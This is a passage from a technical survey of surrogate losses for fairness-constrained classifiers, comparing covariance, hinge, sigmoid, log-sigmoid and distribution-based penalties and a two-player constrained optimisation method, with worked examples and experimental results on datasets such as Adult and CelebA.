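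The version for demographic parity replaces f with min(0, f), which treats all approved people alike and counts rejected people by their distance from the threshold. Unlike the linear score, it depends on the intercept, but it still fails to detect the disparity among the eight applicants. The one rejected applicant in group A contributes −1.5 and the three in group B contribute −0.5 each, so both groups average −0.375 and the score is 0, even though the parity gap is 0.5. Adding 0.25 to every output changes no decision but moves the score to −0.125, which wrongly indicates that the bank favours group B.

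This surrogate is also not convex. For a linear model, min(0, f) is concave (it curves downwards), and the difference between the two groups' averages is neither convex nor concave. Zafar and colleagues use a convex-concave method, which repeatedly replaces the part that has the wrong curvature with a straight-line approximation and solves the resulting convex problem. This method may stop at a local optimum.

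### Paired upper and lower bounds

Zhang, Wu and Wu kept the problem convex by using one surrogate to limit the gap from above and another to limit it from below. They first write the gap as group A's approval rate plus group B's rejection rate, minus 1. Replacing each decision with a hinge then gives:

G_up = average over A of max(1 + f, 0) + average over B of max(1 − f, 0) − 1

G_low = average over A of min(f, 1) + average over B of min(−f, 1) − 1

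The true gap always lies between G_low and G_up. Requiring G_up ≤ τ and G_low ≥ −τ would therefore guarantee a parity gap of at most τ in the training data.

The bounds are too far apart to be useful. For the eight applicants, G_low is −1 and G_up is 1.25. At any output, the upper hinge exceeds the lower one by at least 1, so G_up always exceeds G_low by at least 2. Both requirements can therefore hold only if τ is at least 1, which doesn't restrict the parity gap because the gap can never exceed 1.

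Zhang, Wu and Wu adjust the limits using R, the largest gap that any classifier could have on the data. If R is within the designer's tolerance, no constraint is needed. Otherwise, for the hinge, the requirements become G_up ≤ τ + 1 − R and G_low ≥ −(τ + 1 − R). By the same argument, both can hold only if τ is at least R, so the limit still excludes no classifier. R was 0.967 on Adult and 0.516 on Dutch census data.

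Lohaus and colleagues ran into this problem on a toy dataset of 600 points. The adjusted requirements had no solution for any symmetric limit up to 1.13, or for any upper limit up to 1.95 when the lower limit was 0.

Even so, Zhang, Wu and Wu's method produced much smaller gaps on the Adult and Dutch data than either of Zafar and colleagues' constraints. This is probably because the hinges work as an improved linear score when the limits are loose. For outputs between −1 and 1, G_up equals f̄_A − f̄_B + 1. For outputs below −1, the upper hinge stays at zero, so one very low output in group A can no longer offset many outputs above the threshold.

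### SearchFair: choosing the penalty weight by the true gap

Lohaus and colleagues use the same hinges in a method called SearchFair, but they don't rely on the value of the score. Instead, they train models with different penalty weights and measure each model's actual parity gap. The training problem for a weight λ is:

minimise L(f) + λ × R(f) + β × Ω(f)

Here L is the loss, R(f) is a convex fairness penalty and Ω(f) is the regularisation term. The penalty is signed and depends on which group the model favours when trained without it. If that is group A, R(f) is G_up, and if it is group B, R(f) is −G_low. Raising λ pushes the model away from the favoured group, and a high enough λ usually makes it favour the other group.

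Somewhere in between, the parity gap should be zero. This is certain only if the gap changes continuously with λ, without jumping from positive to negative. Lohaus and colleagues prove continuity under these conditions:

- The training objective is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. A squared penalty on the weights ensures this.
- The fairness penalty stays within a range from −B to B.
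- There is a measure of distance between models, and models that are close together give each person similar outputs.
- In both groups, the share of people with an output of exactly 0 is negligible.
- The groups' features follow probability distributions that satisfy a mild technical condition.

The proof first shows that the trained model moves only a little when λ does. If κ is the minimum curvature of the objective, then:

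distance between f_λ and f_λ′ ≤ √(8B/κ) × √|λ − λ′|

Hardly anyone is exactly at the threshold, so a small change to the model alters few decisions and shifts the population's parity gap only slightly. A model that outputs 0 for everyone would violate the fourth condition, so the designer has to check that training cannot produce such a model.

SearchFair chooses λ by repeatedly halving an interval. Suppose the gap is 0.20 at λ = 0 and −0.10 at λ = 1. SearchFair then trains a model at λ = 0.5. If that model's gap is 0.04, the next model uses λ = 0.75, and each further step halves the interval again. After ten steps, the interval is about 0.001 wide, and SearchFair returns whichever endpoint model has the gap closer to zero. The penalty only has to move the model in the right direction, so the search can still find a fair model when the surrogate gap is large.

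### Six datasets

Lohaus and colleagues compared SearchFair with the covariance constraint on six datasets and repeated every experiment ten times. The datasets were Adult, Dutch, COMPAS, Communities and Crime, German Credit and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos on which the model predicts whether a person is smiling. None of the models received the protected attribute as an input.

Each model computed a weighted sum of a person's similarities to as many as 1,000 people from the training data. With a linear kernel, which is one measure of similarity, the boundary between approval and rejection is straight. With a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, it can bend around small clusters of people. The covariance limit was zero throughout. The following test results are for the flexible RBF models trained for demographic parity:

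| Dataset | Gap, no constraint | Linear score, covariance constraint | Gap, covariance constraint | Gap, SearchFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Adult | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Dutch | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| COMPAS | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| German Credit | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

On Adult, the covariance constraint reduced the linear score from 0.52 to 0.02 but barely changed the parity gap. On CelebA, SearchFair's model had a parity gap of only 0.01 even though its linear score was 0.38, which a tight covariance limit would rule out. A non-convex method by Cotter and colleagues was about as fair as SearchFair.

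The covariance constraint did better with linear models, though the gap was still large on some datasets. It was at most 0.03 on Adult, Dutch and COMPAS, but 0.21 on CelebA and 0.15 on Communities and Crime.

The comparison probably overstates the difference for flexible models, because Lohaus and colleagues chose the regularisation and kernel width for accuracy alone. When they chose these settings for fairness as well, the covariance constraint produced models about as fair as SearchFair's on most datasets. The constraint still failed with linear models on CelebA. They object that such tuning makes it unclear whether the constraint or the choice of settings produced the fairness.

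The fairer models were often less accurate:

| Dataset | Error, no constraint | Error, covariance constraint | Error, SearchFair | Error, same decision for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Adult | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Dutch | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| COMPAS | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| German Credit | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

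On Adult, SearchFair came close to making the same prediction for everyone, which would give a parity gap of zero but make the model useless. The linear models trained with the covariance constraint did the same, so a zero gap on this dataset is weak evidence that a training method works. The results on CelebA and Dutch are more convincing, because SearchFair nearly closed the gap there while making far fewer errors than a constant prediction would.

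### What the guarantee leaves out

The continuity theorem concerns the gap in the whole population, which SearchFair has to estimate from a sample. In a sample, the gap changes in steps, so the search may not reach exactly zero. A model that is fair on the training data can also be unfair to new people. When Lohaus and colleagues trained flexible models for equal opportunity on Communities and Crime, SearchFair left an average gap of 0.30 in the test data, the same as the covariance constraint. That dataset has only 1,500 training examples, and equal opportunity uses only those with a positive outcome.

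The theorem also does not guarantee that the search can start. The designer has to find two penalty weights that give gaps with opposite signs, and must choose another penalty if no such pair exists. The strong convexity requirement rules out ordinary neural networks. Equalised odds would also be harder, because it requires two gaps to be zero at once, which adjusting a single weight generally can't achieve.

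A model with a zero gap can also have poor accuracy, as the Adult results show. Lohaus and colleagues prove that a fair and accurate model exists if people with the same true outcome are sufficiently similar to each other, by a margin that does not depend on their group. They do not prove that SearchFair finds this model.

In *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) study the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. They ask when minimising a smoothed loss together with a signed, smoothed fairness penalty leads to the same decisions as minimising the exact versions. This depends on the slopes of both surrogates at the threshold and on how the two interact, so designers cannot choose them separately. They can build suitable pairs from the logistic, hinge and exponential losses.

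For these pairs, Song and colleagues also prove that as the smoothed objective approaches its minimum, the exact objective approaches its minimum too. But the minimum is taken over all possible functions, and a linear model may remain well above it however much data it has. The result also applies to the combined objective, so a low fairness score alone does not show that the parity gap is small.

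## Steep, bounded surrogates: a closer match to the criterion and a harder search

The covariance constraint fails because one extreme output can offset many ordinary ones. Passing each output through an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 prevents this, because each person then counts for at least zero and at most one approval. Making the curve steeper brings the score closer to the true parity gap, but it also flattens the curve away from the decision threshold, leaving little gradient for training.

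### Four imitations of the step function

The most common curve is the sigmoid, the formula that turned weighted sums into soft memberships in the search for groups:

σ(f) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

The sigmoid equals 0.5 at the threshold and approaches 1 for high outputs and 0 for low ones. Let φ stand for any such surrogate. The smooth gap S is the average of φ(f) in group A minus its average in group B. For the eight loan applicants, the sigmoid's averages are 0.512 and 0.488, so the smooth gap is 0.025, although the parity gap is 0.5. The sigmoid does provide slopes, so raising B1's output from −0.5 to −0.4 lowers the smooth gap by about 0.006, while the parity gap stays the same.

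Multiplying the output by a constant α before applying the sigmoid makes the curve steeper. Yao and colleagues call this scaled version the general sigmoid. With α = 10, the smooth gap for the same applicants is 0.490.

Padh, Antognini and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm*, use the hyperbolic tangent:

φ(f) = tanh(c × max(0, f))

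For approved people, this is the upper half of a sigmoid with α = 2c, stretched to run from 0 to 1. For rejected people, it is exactly 0. Padh and colleagues chose c = 3 after experiments, noting that a larger c matches the criterion more closely but gives worse gradients.

Khatti and colleagues start from a ramp that rises in a straight line from 0 at an output of −0.5 to 1 at 0.5, and then round its two corners. Their building block is a smooth version of max(t, 0):

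m(t) = (t + √(t² + μ)) / 2

φ(f) = 1 − m(1 − m(f + 0.5))

The constant μ controls the rounding, and setting μ = 0 gives the ramp itself. With a positive μ, the curve dips below 0 by about μ/4 for very low outputs, which is harmless if μ is small.

For the eight applicants, these curves give the following values:

| Surrogate | Smooth gap | Slope at −0.5 | Slope at 0.5 | Slope at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
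| Sigmoid | 0.025 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Sigmoid, α = 10 | 0.490 | 0.066 | 0.066 | 0.000003 |
| Hyperbolic tangent, c = 3 | 0.429 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.0015 |
| Smoothed step, μ = 0.01 | 0.429 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.0025 |

### Why a better match costs slope

For the sigmoid, the link between match and slope is exact. Let e be the surrogate's error for one person, meaning the distance between σ(αf) and the true decision of 0 or 1. The slope at that person's output is:

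α × e × (1 − e)

A person therefore affects training only to the extent that the surrogate differs from their yes-or-no decision. At an output of 1.5, the plain sigmoid has an error of 0.18 and a slope of 0.15. With α = 10, the error falls to 0.0000003 and the slope to 0.000003. At the threshold, the slope rises from 0.25 to 2.5, so with a steep sigmoid nearly all the influence on training comes from the few people whose outputs are close to the threshold. If nobody is close to it, the gradient is almost zero and gives the search little guidance, much as with the original yes-or-no criterion.

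The smoothed step's slope shrinks as the inverse square of the distance from the threshold, which is slower than the sigmoid's exponential decline. When both have α = 10 and μ is 0.01, the smoothed step's slope at an output of 1.5 is about 0.0001, roughly 40 times the sigmoid's.

The hyperbolic tangent has a different weakness. Its slope is zero for everyone the model rejects, so the fairness term cannot raise the outputs of rejected members of group B towards approval. It can only lower the outputs of approved members of group A or raise those of already approved members of group B. New approvals in B have to come from the accuracy loss, or from parameters that happen to move the outputs of approved and rejected people together.

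A designer could begin with a shallow curve and steepen it during training, as Xu and Vreeken do with the temperature in their search for groups. This would give people far from the threshold some influence early on, but the final problem would still have many local optima.

### The log-sigmoid: keeping the slope on one side

In 2021, Bendekgey and Sudderth, in *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints*, proposed a compromise for neural networks. They had found that the linear score can ruin a model's predictions when it serves as a penalty, because nothing stops it from falling. Suppose the penalty is λ times the signed linear score, and some yes-or-no feature is more common in group A than in B. Lowering the weight on that feature raises the loss for people who have the feature and a positive true outcome, but it also reduces the penalty. Above a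 critical value of λ, the reduction is always larger:

λ* = P(feature and y = 1) / (P(feature | A) − P(feature | B))

Beyond that value, training can improve its objective without limit by making a single weight more negative. On Adult, the feature for jobs in protective services gives a critical value of about 0.066. Only 4% of people have such a job, so accuracy hardly suffers, but the predicted probabilities for those people become absurd.

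A single person can have a similar effect. In a small artificial dataset, Bendekgey and Sudderth added one distant member of group B whom the model already classified correctly. They then tuned the penalty until the parity gap was 0.03. The linear method's accuracy was 0.74 without this person and 0.53 with them.

Their alternative is the log-sigmoid:

g(f) = −log σ(−f) = log(1 + e^f)

The function is close to 0 for low outputs and rises almost in a straight line for high ones. A very low output therefore cannot offset many high ones, and the slope is still close to 1 at very high outputs. The function is also the ordinary logistic loss for someone whose true outcome is negative, so a fairness penalty built from it amounts to changing how much each training example counts.

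For demographic parity, Bendekgey and Sudderth use g for people with negative outcomes and log σ(f) for people with positive ones. If the groups are equal in size and λ is 0.1, each bad borrower in A and each good borrower in B has a weight of 1.2 in the loss, while each good borrower in A and each bad borrower in B has a weight of 0.8. As long as λ is no larger than the smaller group's share of the data, no weight is negative, and logistic regression remains convex. This version gives no useful bound on the parity gap, so the designer has to train with several values of λ and measure the resulting gap for each.

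A second version adds group A's approvals to group B's rejections and subtracts 1, the same rearrangement that Zhang, Wu and Wu used with hinges. Divided by log 2, the log-sigmoid is never below the step function, so the resulting score is never below the parity gap. This bound is loose. The score is 1.25 for the eight applicants, and it is at least 1 for any model that gives both groups the same distribution of outputs, because g(f) + g(−f) is never less than 2 log 2. A limit of 0.05 on the score would therefore exclude every model that treats the groups identically. The bound does ensure that if a flexible model can reach a low enough score, group A's advantage must eventually disappear, though the model may then favour B.

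The plain sigmoid has a guarantee of the same kind. Twice the sigmoid is never below the step function, so the parity gap is at most 1 + 2S, where S is the smooth gap. When S is zero, this bound is 1, which every classifier satisfies.

Bendekgey and Sudderth tested these scores on deep networks. Two networks predicted whether people were smiling, one in photos from CelebA and the other in photos from Faces of the World. A third, the language model BERT, predicted from the text of Yelp reviews whether the reviewer had given at least four stars. The protected attribute was sex or gender, which for the Yelp data they inferred from first names.

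On CelebA, where training started from scratch, the linear score broke down almost immediately. The average log-likelihood, which measures how well predicted probabilities fit the true outcomes, was about 1,000 times worse than with the other scores. The failure was milder on the other two datasets, where training started from networks pretrained on other data. Scores with a sharp corner at the threshold could also break down, and in separate tests training with them converged about ten times more slowly than with the log-sigmoid.

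The weighted log-sigmoid never broke down in these experiments. The upper-bounded version was equally stable but gave poorer probabilities, possibly because it penalises confident predictions. The sigmoid was slightly less accurate on the large datasets. Bendekgey and Sudderth conjecture that this is due to additional local optima, which one would expect from a curve that is flat at both ends. On Faces of the World, the networks were much more accurate than SearchFair's kernel models.

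### The surrogate gap

Yao and colleagues write the surrogate gap as a difference between average errors:

G − S = average over A of (H(f) − φ(f)) − average over B of (H(f) − φ(f))

For the eight applicants it is 0.475 with the plain sigmoid and 0.010 with α = 10. Errors cancel when they are equal on average in both groups, as they are when the groups' outputs have the same distribution. A poor approximation of the step function then does no harm, but a designer who needs a fairness constraint usually cannot assume that the distributions match.

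Yao and colleagues attribute large surrogate gaps to people far from the threshold. Their argument applies to unbounded surrogates such as the linear score, which gives an approved person with an output of 20 an error of −19. With the sigmoid, which is bounded, the same person has almost no error, and the largest errors, up to 0.5 each, occur for people close to the threshold.

In experiments with linear classifiers on Adult, COMPAS and the bank's marketing data, the scaled sigmoid gave smaller parity gaps than the linear, hinge and log-sigmoid scores, and its results varied less between runs. Yao and colleagues also tried to remove the surrogate gap directly, by multiplying group B's surrogate values by a factor that makes the smooth gap equal the parity gap. They repeatedly retrain the model and update the factor until the factor settles. This helped the unbounded surrogates but sometimes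 made the bounded ones slightly less fair. One possible reason for caution is that, for the eight applicants, the plain sigmoid's factor would be 0.026, so group B would almost vanish from the score and its slopes.

### How large the parity gap can be

A bounded surrogate allows a guarantee that the linear score cannot give. Suppose that each person's surrogate value is between 0 and 1 and within γ of their true decision, and that the smooth gap is at most ε. Let group A be the group with the higher approval rate. Its approved members have values of at least 1 − γ and its rejected members have values of at least 0, so its average is at least (1 − γ)r_A. In group B, approved members have values of at most 1 and rejected members of at most γ, so the average is at most r_B + γ(1 − r_B). Subtracting gives:

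S ≥ (1 − γ)(r_A − r_B) − γ

Since S is at most ε, the parity gap satisfies:

|G| ≤ (ε + γ) / (1 − γ)

The scaled sigmoid reaches this limit almost exactly on the eight applicants, where γ is 0.0067 and ε is 0.490. These values give 0.500, the true gap.

Both published versions of this limit are wrong because they are too small. Yao and colleagues give ε/2 + γ, and Khatti and colleagues, who adapted their theorem, give ε + γ. For the eight applicants, these limits are 0.252 and 0.497, both below the actual gap of 0.5.

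Another example makes the error easier to see. Let γ be 0.1 and let each group have nine people:

| Group | Surrogate values | Smooth average | True approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | one approved at 0.9, eight rejected at 0 | 0.1 | 1/9 |
| B | nine rejected at 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The smooth gap is 0, so both published limits equal 0.1. The true gap is 0.111, which is exactly what the derivation above allows. A sigmoid never reaches 0, but at an output of −20 it is about 0.000000002, which is too small to matter in practice.

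The appendix by Khatti and colleagues replaces φ with 2φ − 1, a curve that runs from −1 to 1. This doubles every distance, so a value that was within γ of 1 is now guaranteed only to be within 2γ of it, but the proof still uses γ. Correcting this step gives ε + 2γ, a valid limit that is tighter than (ε + γ)/(1 − γ) only when both limits exceed 1 and are therefore uninformative.

The proof in the 2024 version of Yao and colleagues' paper assumes that the surrogate is zero at the threshold and that its value at −f is the negative of its value at f. The hyperbolic tangent has both properties if it runs from −1 to 1, and ε/2 + γ is correct for such a curve. The proof then substitutes the sigmoid, which equals 0.5 at the threshold and has neither property.

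These corrections matter little when γ is tiny. A larger problem is that every single person has to be within γ of their true decision, and some people are usually near the threshold. Yao and colleagues extend their theorem to allow exceptions. In the corrected derivation, if shares k_A and k_B of the two groups are exceptions, the limit becomes:

|G| ≤ (ε + γ + (0.5 − γ)(k_A + k_B)) / (1 − γ)

With ε = 0.02 and γ = 0.01, the limit is 0.03 without exceptions and 0.08 if 5% of each group are exceptions.

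Training can create such exceptions. With α = 10, suppose the bank's model raises the scores of the three rejected applicants in group B from −0.5 to −0.01. Each now has a surrogate value of 0.475, so the smooth gap falls from 0.490 to 0.139. The bank still rejects all three, so the parity gap remains 0.5. SLIDE's ramp can similarly undercount people just past its tolerance. The designer can detect this by computing the actual parity gap.

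### Results with steep surrogates

Padh and colleagues trained small neural networks with the hyperbolic tangent. Instead of fixing a penalty weight, their algorithm looks at each step for a direction that lowers both the prediction loss and the fairness loss. These are the test results for demographic parity:

| Dataset | Gap, no constraint | Gap, tanh | Gap, SearchFair | Error, no constraint | Error, tanh | Error, SearchFair |
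|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| COMPAS | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Dutch | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| CelebA | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The SearchFair results come from Lohaus and colleagues, and some probably describe its linear models, which would explain why they differ from the earlier table. The networks kept nearly all their accuracy but left a gap of 0.04 to 0.09. Padh and colleagues deliberately picked a compromise between accuracy and fairness from each training run, so the remaining gap does not show that the surrogate failed. On COMPAS the tanh network is clearly preferable, since SearchFair's error of 0.45 is about the same as making one decision for everyone.

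Khatti and colleagues tested whether a steep surrogate achieves the level of fairness the designer asks for. They trained a network with two hidden layers on Adult and a linear model on Law School, which records whether law students passed the bar exam. They constrained training with the two inequalities behind the four-fifths rule, using 0.8 and other target ratios. After training, they computed the ratio of the groups' actual rates.

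Without scaling, models trained with the smoothed step almost reached the target ratio, while models trained with the sigmoid fell far short. This is partly because the models output probabilities between 0 and 1. If the threshold is 0.5, no prediction can be more than 0.5 away from it, so the unscaled sigmoid gives everyone a value between 0.38 and 0.62. The ratio of two such averages is never below 0.61, so a target lower than that does not restrict the model. The unscaled smoothed step covers nearly the whole range from 0 to 1 over the same distances, so comparing its group averages is roughly the same as comparing the groups' average predicted probabilities.

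When Khatti and colleagues multiplied the distances by 50, the target and achieved ratios matched closely for both curves. The match is informative only above a ratio of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 on Law School and 0.3 to 0.4 on Adult, because below those levels the models already met the target and the constraint had no effect. The covariance constraint, by contrast, offered no simple way to tell which limit would produce a given ratio.

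They report that scaling did not make training harder. This is surprising because the curve is so steep near the threshold that its slope is only about 0.0000001 at a predicted probability of 0.9. Using the whole dataset in each training step may have helped, since somebody was probably always near the threshold. The algorithm may also have helped, because it chose each step by solving a small problem with straight-line approximations of the constraints. When a constraint's slope is small, this method takes a larger step, whereas gradient descent on a penalty barely moves.

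Khatti and colleagues also compared constraints with penalties. A stricter constraint always produced a fairer model, but a larger penalty weight sometimes made the Law School model less fair, and on both datasets the effect of a given weight was hard to predict. However, the two methods also used different fairness measures, since the penalty was the squared parity gap and the constraint was on the ratio. The slope of a squared gap shrinks as the gap closes, which could account for some of the difference in results.

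Their last experiment added a second constraint, on a measure they call equal impact. The table shows accuracy on the training data:

| Dataset | Target ratio | Four-fifths type only | Equal impact only | Both | Same prediction for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law School | 0.8 | 90.1% | 89.9% | 90.1% | 89.1% |
| Law School | 0.9 | 89.9% | 89.5% | 89.9% | 89.1% |
| Adult | 0.8 | 81.4% | 84.6% | 75.7% | 75.6% |
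| Adult | 0.9 | 80.8% | 84.0% | 75.7% | 75.6% |

Khatti and colleagues present the combined results as evidence that the method can satisfy several criteria at once. On Adult, however, the model with both constraints at a ratio of 0.8 made only 32 more correct predictions out of 26,048 than a rule that assigns everyone a low income. Among the 8,612 women, it made only one more than that rule. It satisfied both constraints by giving hardly anyone a favourable prediction. The Law School models were not much better than a rule that predicts every student passes, and such a rule has a perfect ratio.

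The closer match also took longer to compute on Adult, where an average training run on a laptop took 380 minutes with the smoothed step, 217 with the sigmoid and 149 with the covariance constraint. On Law School, all three took about 11 minutes.

### Averaging the gap over all thresholds

A steep surrogate needs a known threshold to imitate. Lenders often build a model that scores applicants and choose the cut-off later, so a model that is fair at one cut-off may be unfair at the one they eventually use. Franks and Miroshnikov (2025), in *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics*, use scores that cover every cut-off. Let G(t) be the parity gap when the threshold is t. For model scores between 0 and 1, one such measure is:

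W = ∫ |G(t)| dt, over all t from 0 to 1

When every threshold is equally likely, the average size of the parity gap equals the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two groups' score distributions. This is the average distance one group's scores would have to move to match the other group's distribution.

W fixes the fault in the covariance constraint, which lets positive and negative parity gaps cancel. The linear score, f̄_A − f̄_B, equals the same integral without the absolute value. For the eight applicants, the parity gap is −0.25 for thresholds between −1.5 and −0.5, 0.5 between −0.5 and 0.5, and −0.25 between 0.5 and 1.5. The signed areas add up to 0, which is the linear score, and the absolute areas add up to 1, which is W. If W is zero, the two groups have the same distribution of scores and therefore the same approval rate at every threshold.

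For training, Franks and Miroshnikov replace the step function with a ramp or a scaled sigmoid at each of many thresholds and average the results. Different people are close to each threshold, so people with very high or low scores also contribute a slope. A related measure, the energy distance, needs no imitation of the step function at all. It integrates 2G(t)² instead of |G(t)|, which gives the same result as a comparison of pairs of people:

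2 × average |a − b| − average |a − a′| − average |b − b′|

Here a and a′ are scores from group A, and b and b′ are scores from group B. For the eight applicants, the terms are 2.25, 0.75 and 0.75, so the distance is 0.75. The formula uses only differences between scores, which change smoothly with the model except where two scores are equal.

Franks and Miroshnikov use these measures to correct existing models. They subtract a weighted sum of simple functions from the model's score and train only the weights. This works even for models built from decision trees, whose outputs change in jumps. The corrected model doesn't need the protected attribute to make a decision. In two artificial datasets of 20,000 people, the original models had average gaps of 0.17 and 0.13. Corrections with 40 weights on combinations of the model's own trees balanced fairness and accuracy better than corrections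 with one weight for each of the five input features.

Equal rates at every cut-off are more than a lender with a fixed cut-off needs, and requiring them may reduce accuracy. The average can also be low when the gap at the lender's own cut-off is large. If the parity gap is 0.5 over a twentieth of the cut-offs and 0 elsewhere, W is only 0.025, yet the lender's cut-off may be in that twentieth. Franks and Miroshnikov therefore allow some cut-offs to count more than others. A lender that expects to set its cut-off between 0.6 and 0.8 can restrict the average to that range. As the range narrows to a single cut-off, the average becomes the ordinary parity gap, and training again depends on the few people whose scores are close to that cut-off.

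## Using the surrogate only where a gradient is needed: training as a two-player game

A training algorithm needs gradients to update a model, but it can measure the model's parity gap without them by counting actual decisions. The training method in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) therefore uses a smooth surrogate to update the model and the actual decisions to set how heavily unfairness is penalised.

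### Prices on unfairness

A Lagrange multiplier is a penalty weight that the algorithm adjusts during training. Suppose a designer wants some quantity g(w) to be at most 0, such as the parity gap minus the largest gap allowed. The algorithm works with the Lagrangian:

L(w, λ) = loss(w) + λ × g(w), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ sets the penalty per unit of violation. It rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls while the model is within it, but never below zero. If there are several constraints, each has its own multiplier, and the designer chooses only the limits.

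This procedure is a game in which one player chooses the model to make L small and the other chooses the multipliers to make it large. The game is zero-sum because any change in L helps one player as much as it hurts the other. In a convex problem, the game has an equilibrium at which neither player gains by changing their choice, and the model there has the lowest loss of any model that meets the limits. Without convexity, the game may have no equilibrium at a single model.

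Suppose a designer wants a parity gap of exactly 0 and only two models are available. The multiplier on the gap can be negative here, because a gap in either direction is a violation.

| Model | Error | Parity gap | Total cost at price 0.1 | at price 0.2 | at price 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.160 | 0.170 | 0.180 |
| Second | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.165 |

When the multiplier is below 0.2, the first model has the lower penalised loss, and its positive gap raises the multiplier. Above 0.2, the second model has the lower penalised loss, and its negative gap lowers the multiplier. Training therefore alternates between the two models. If it chooses the first 1/3 of the time and the second 2/3 of the time, the average gap is 0.10/3 − 0.05 × 2/3 = 0, and the multiplier stays close to 0.2.

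The lender can use this mixture by drawing one of the models at random for each applicant, with the mixture's probabilities. Each group's expected approval rate is then the weighted average of its rates under the two models, so the expected gap is 0 and the expected error is 0.17. The lender must draw separately for each applicant, because drawing one model for the whole year would give a gap of either 0.10 or −0.05.

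### The surrogate for one player, the true decisions for the other

Updating a price requires only the size of the violation, not its slope. Cotter and colleagues therefore give the two players different objectives. Let λ₀ be the weight on the loss and λ₁ to λₘ the weights on the m constraints, with all the weights adding up to 1. The price of constraint i is then λᵢ/λ₀. Let g̃ᵢ be a smooth surrogate that is never below gᵢ:

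- the model player minimises λ₀ × loss(w) + Σ λᵢ × g̃ᵢ(w)
- the price player maximises Σ λᵢ × gᵢ(w)

The game is no longer zero-sum. With the hinge upper bound on the parity gap for the eight loan applicants, raising B1's output from −0.5 to −0.4 lowers the surrogate by 0.025, which benefits the model player. The bank still rejects B1, so the price player loses nothing. Computer scientists know of no efficient way to find an equilibrium in general games of this kind, so Cotter and colleagues aim for a weaker kind of equilibrium.

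Their algorithm keeps a square table M, with one row and one column for the loss and for each constraint:

1. Set the model's parameters to 0 and every entry of M to 1/(m + 1), so that each column adds up to 1.
2. Find the weights that M leaves unchanged, which means solving Mλ = λ.
3. On a mini-batch, compute the slopes of the model player's objective and the true violation vⱼ of each constraint. The loss counts as having a violation of 0.
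4. Move the parameters a small step downhill.
5. Multiply the entry in row j and column i of M by e^(η × vⱼ × λᵢ), where η is a step size. Then rescale each column to add up to 1.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for T rounds, keeping the model from each round. In the final mixture, a model's probability is proportional to λ₀ in its round.

With one constraint, the loss and the constraint each start with a weight of 0.5. If the violation is 0.4 and η is 1, the constraint's weight rises to 0.55 and the loss's weight falls to 0.45, so the ratio of the constraint's weight to the loss's weight rises from 1 to about 1.22. Once the model is well within the limit, weight moves back to the loss.

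The table M ensures that, over many rounds, the price player could have gained almost nothing by always moving the weight on the loss to any one constraint j. The average of λ₀ × gⱼ is therefore close to zero or negative. Because λ₀ also sets each model's probability, the mixture nearly satisfies constraint j.

### What the theorem guarantees

Let e_w and e_λ be the amounts by which the model player and the price player could still have improved on average, and let λ̄₀ be the average weight on the loss. Cotter and colleagues prove that:

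- the mixture's expected violation of each true constraint is at most e_λ/λ̄₀
- its expected loss is at most (e_w + e_λ)/λ̄₀ above the lowest loss of any model that meets the surrogate constraints

Both e_w and e_λ shrink in proportion to 1/√T if the loss and the surrogates are convex functions of the parameters. This condition excludes neural networks. Cotter and colleagues also describe a version that doesn't require convexity, but it assumes a solver that can nearly minimise any non-convex objective. In practice, they use ordinary gradient descent and give up the guarantee.

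The theorem compares the mixture only with models that meet the surrogate constraints, so its guarantee is no stronger than it would be if both players used the surrogate. Cotter and colleagues expect a benefit in practice, because many more models meet the true constraints than the surrogate ones.

The theorem also requires that some model satisfy every surrogate constraint by some margin, since otherwise λ̄₀ could approach zero and make both of the theorem's bounds useless. No model satisfies the paired hinge bounds on the parity gap at any limit below 1, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee to a designer who uses them.

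### From a hundred models to three

A mixture of every model from thousands of rounds would be impractical. Cotter and colleagues reduce it with a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. They compute each model's loss and true constraint violations on the training data, then look for the probabilities that give the lowest average loss while keeping each constraint's average violation within a small tolerance. With m constraints, an optimal solution needs at most m + 1 models, so two are enough for the single constraint in the example above.

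They tested the method on Adult with linear models, 32,561 training and validation records, and 16,281 test records. Among people with high incomes, the rate of favourable predictions for women, men, black people and white people each had to be at least 95% of the overall rate. They saved a model every 50 steps, which gave 100 candidates. These are the test results:

| Training | Models | Error | Women | Men | Black people | White people |
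|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1 | 14.2% | 89.5% | 102% | 81.6% | 101% |
| Surrogate for both players | 100 | 16.3% | 114% | 97.5% | 126% | 99.8% |
| Surrogate for both, reduced | 3 | 15.5% | 106% | 99.0% | 111% | 101% |
| Surrogate for model player only | 100 | 14.4% | 94.1% | 101% | 94.9% | 100% |
| Surrogate for model player only, reduced | 3 | 14.2% | 94.4% | 101% | 94.9% | 100% |

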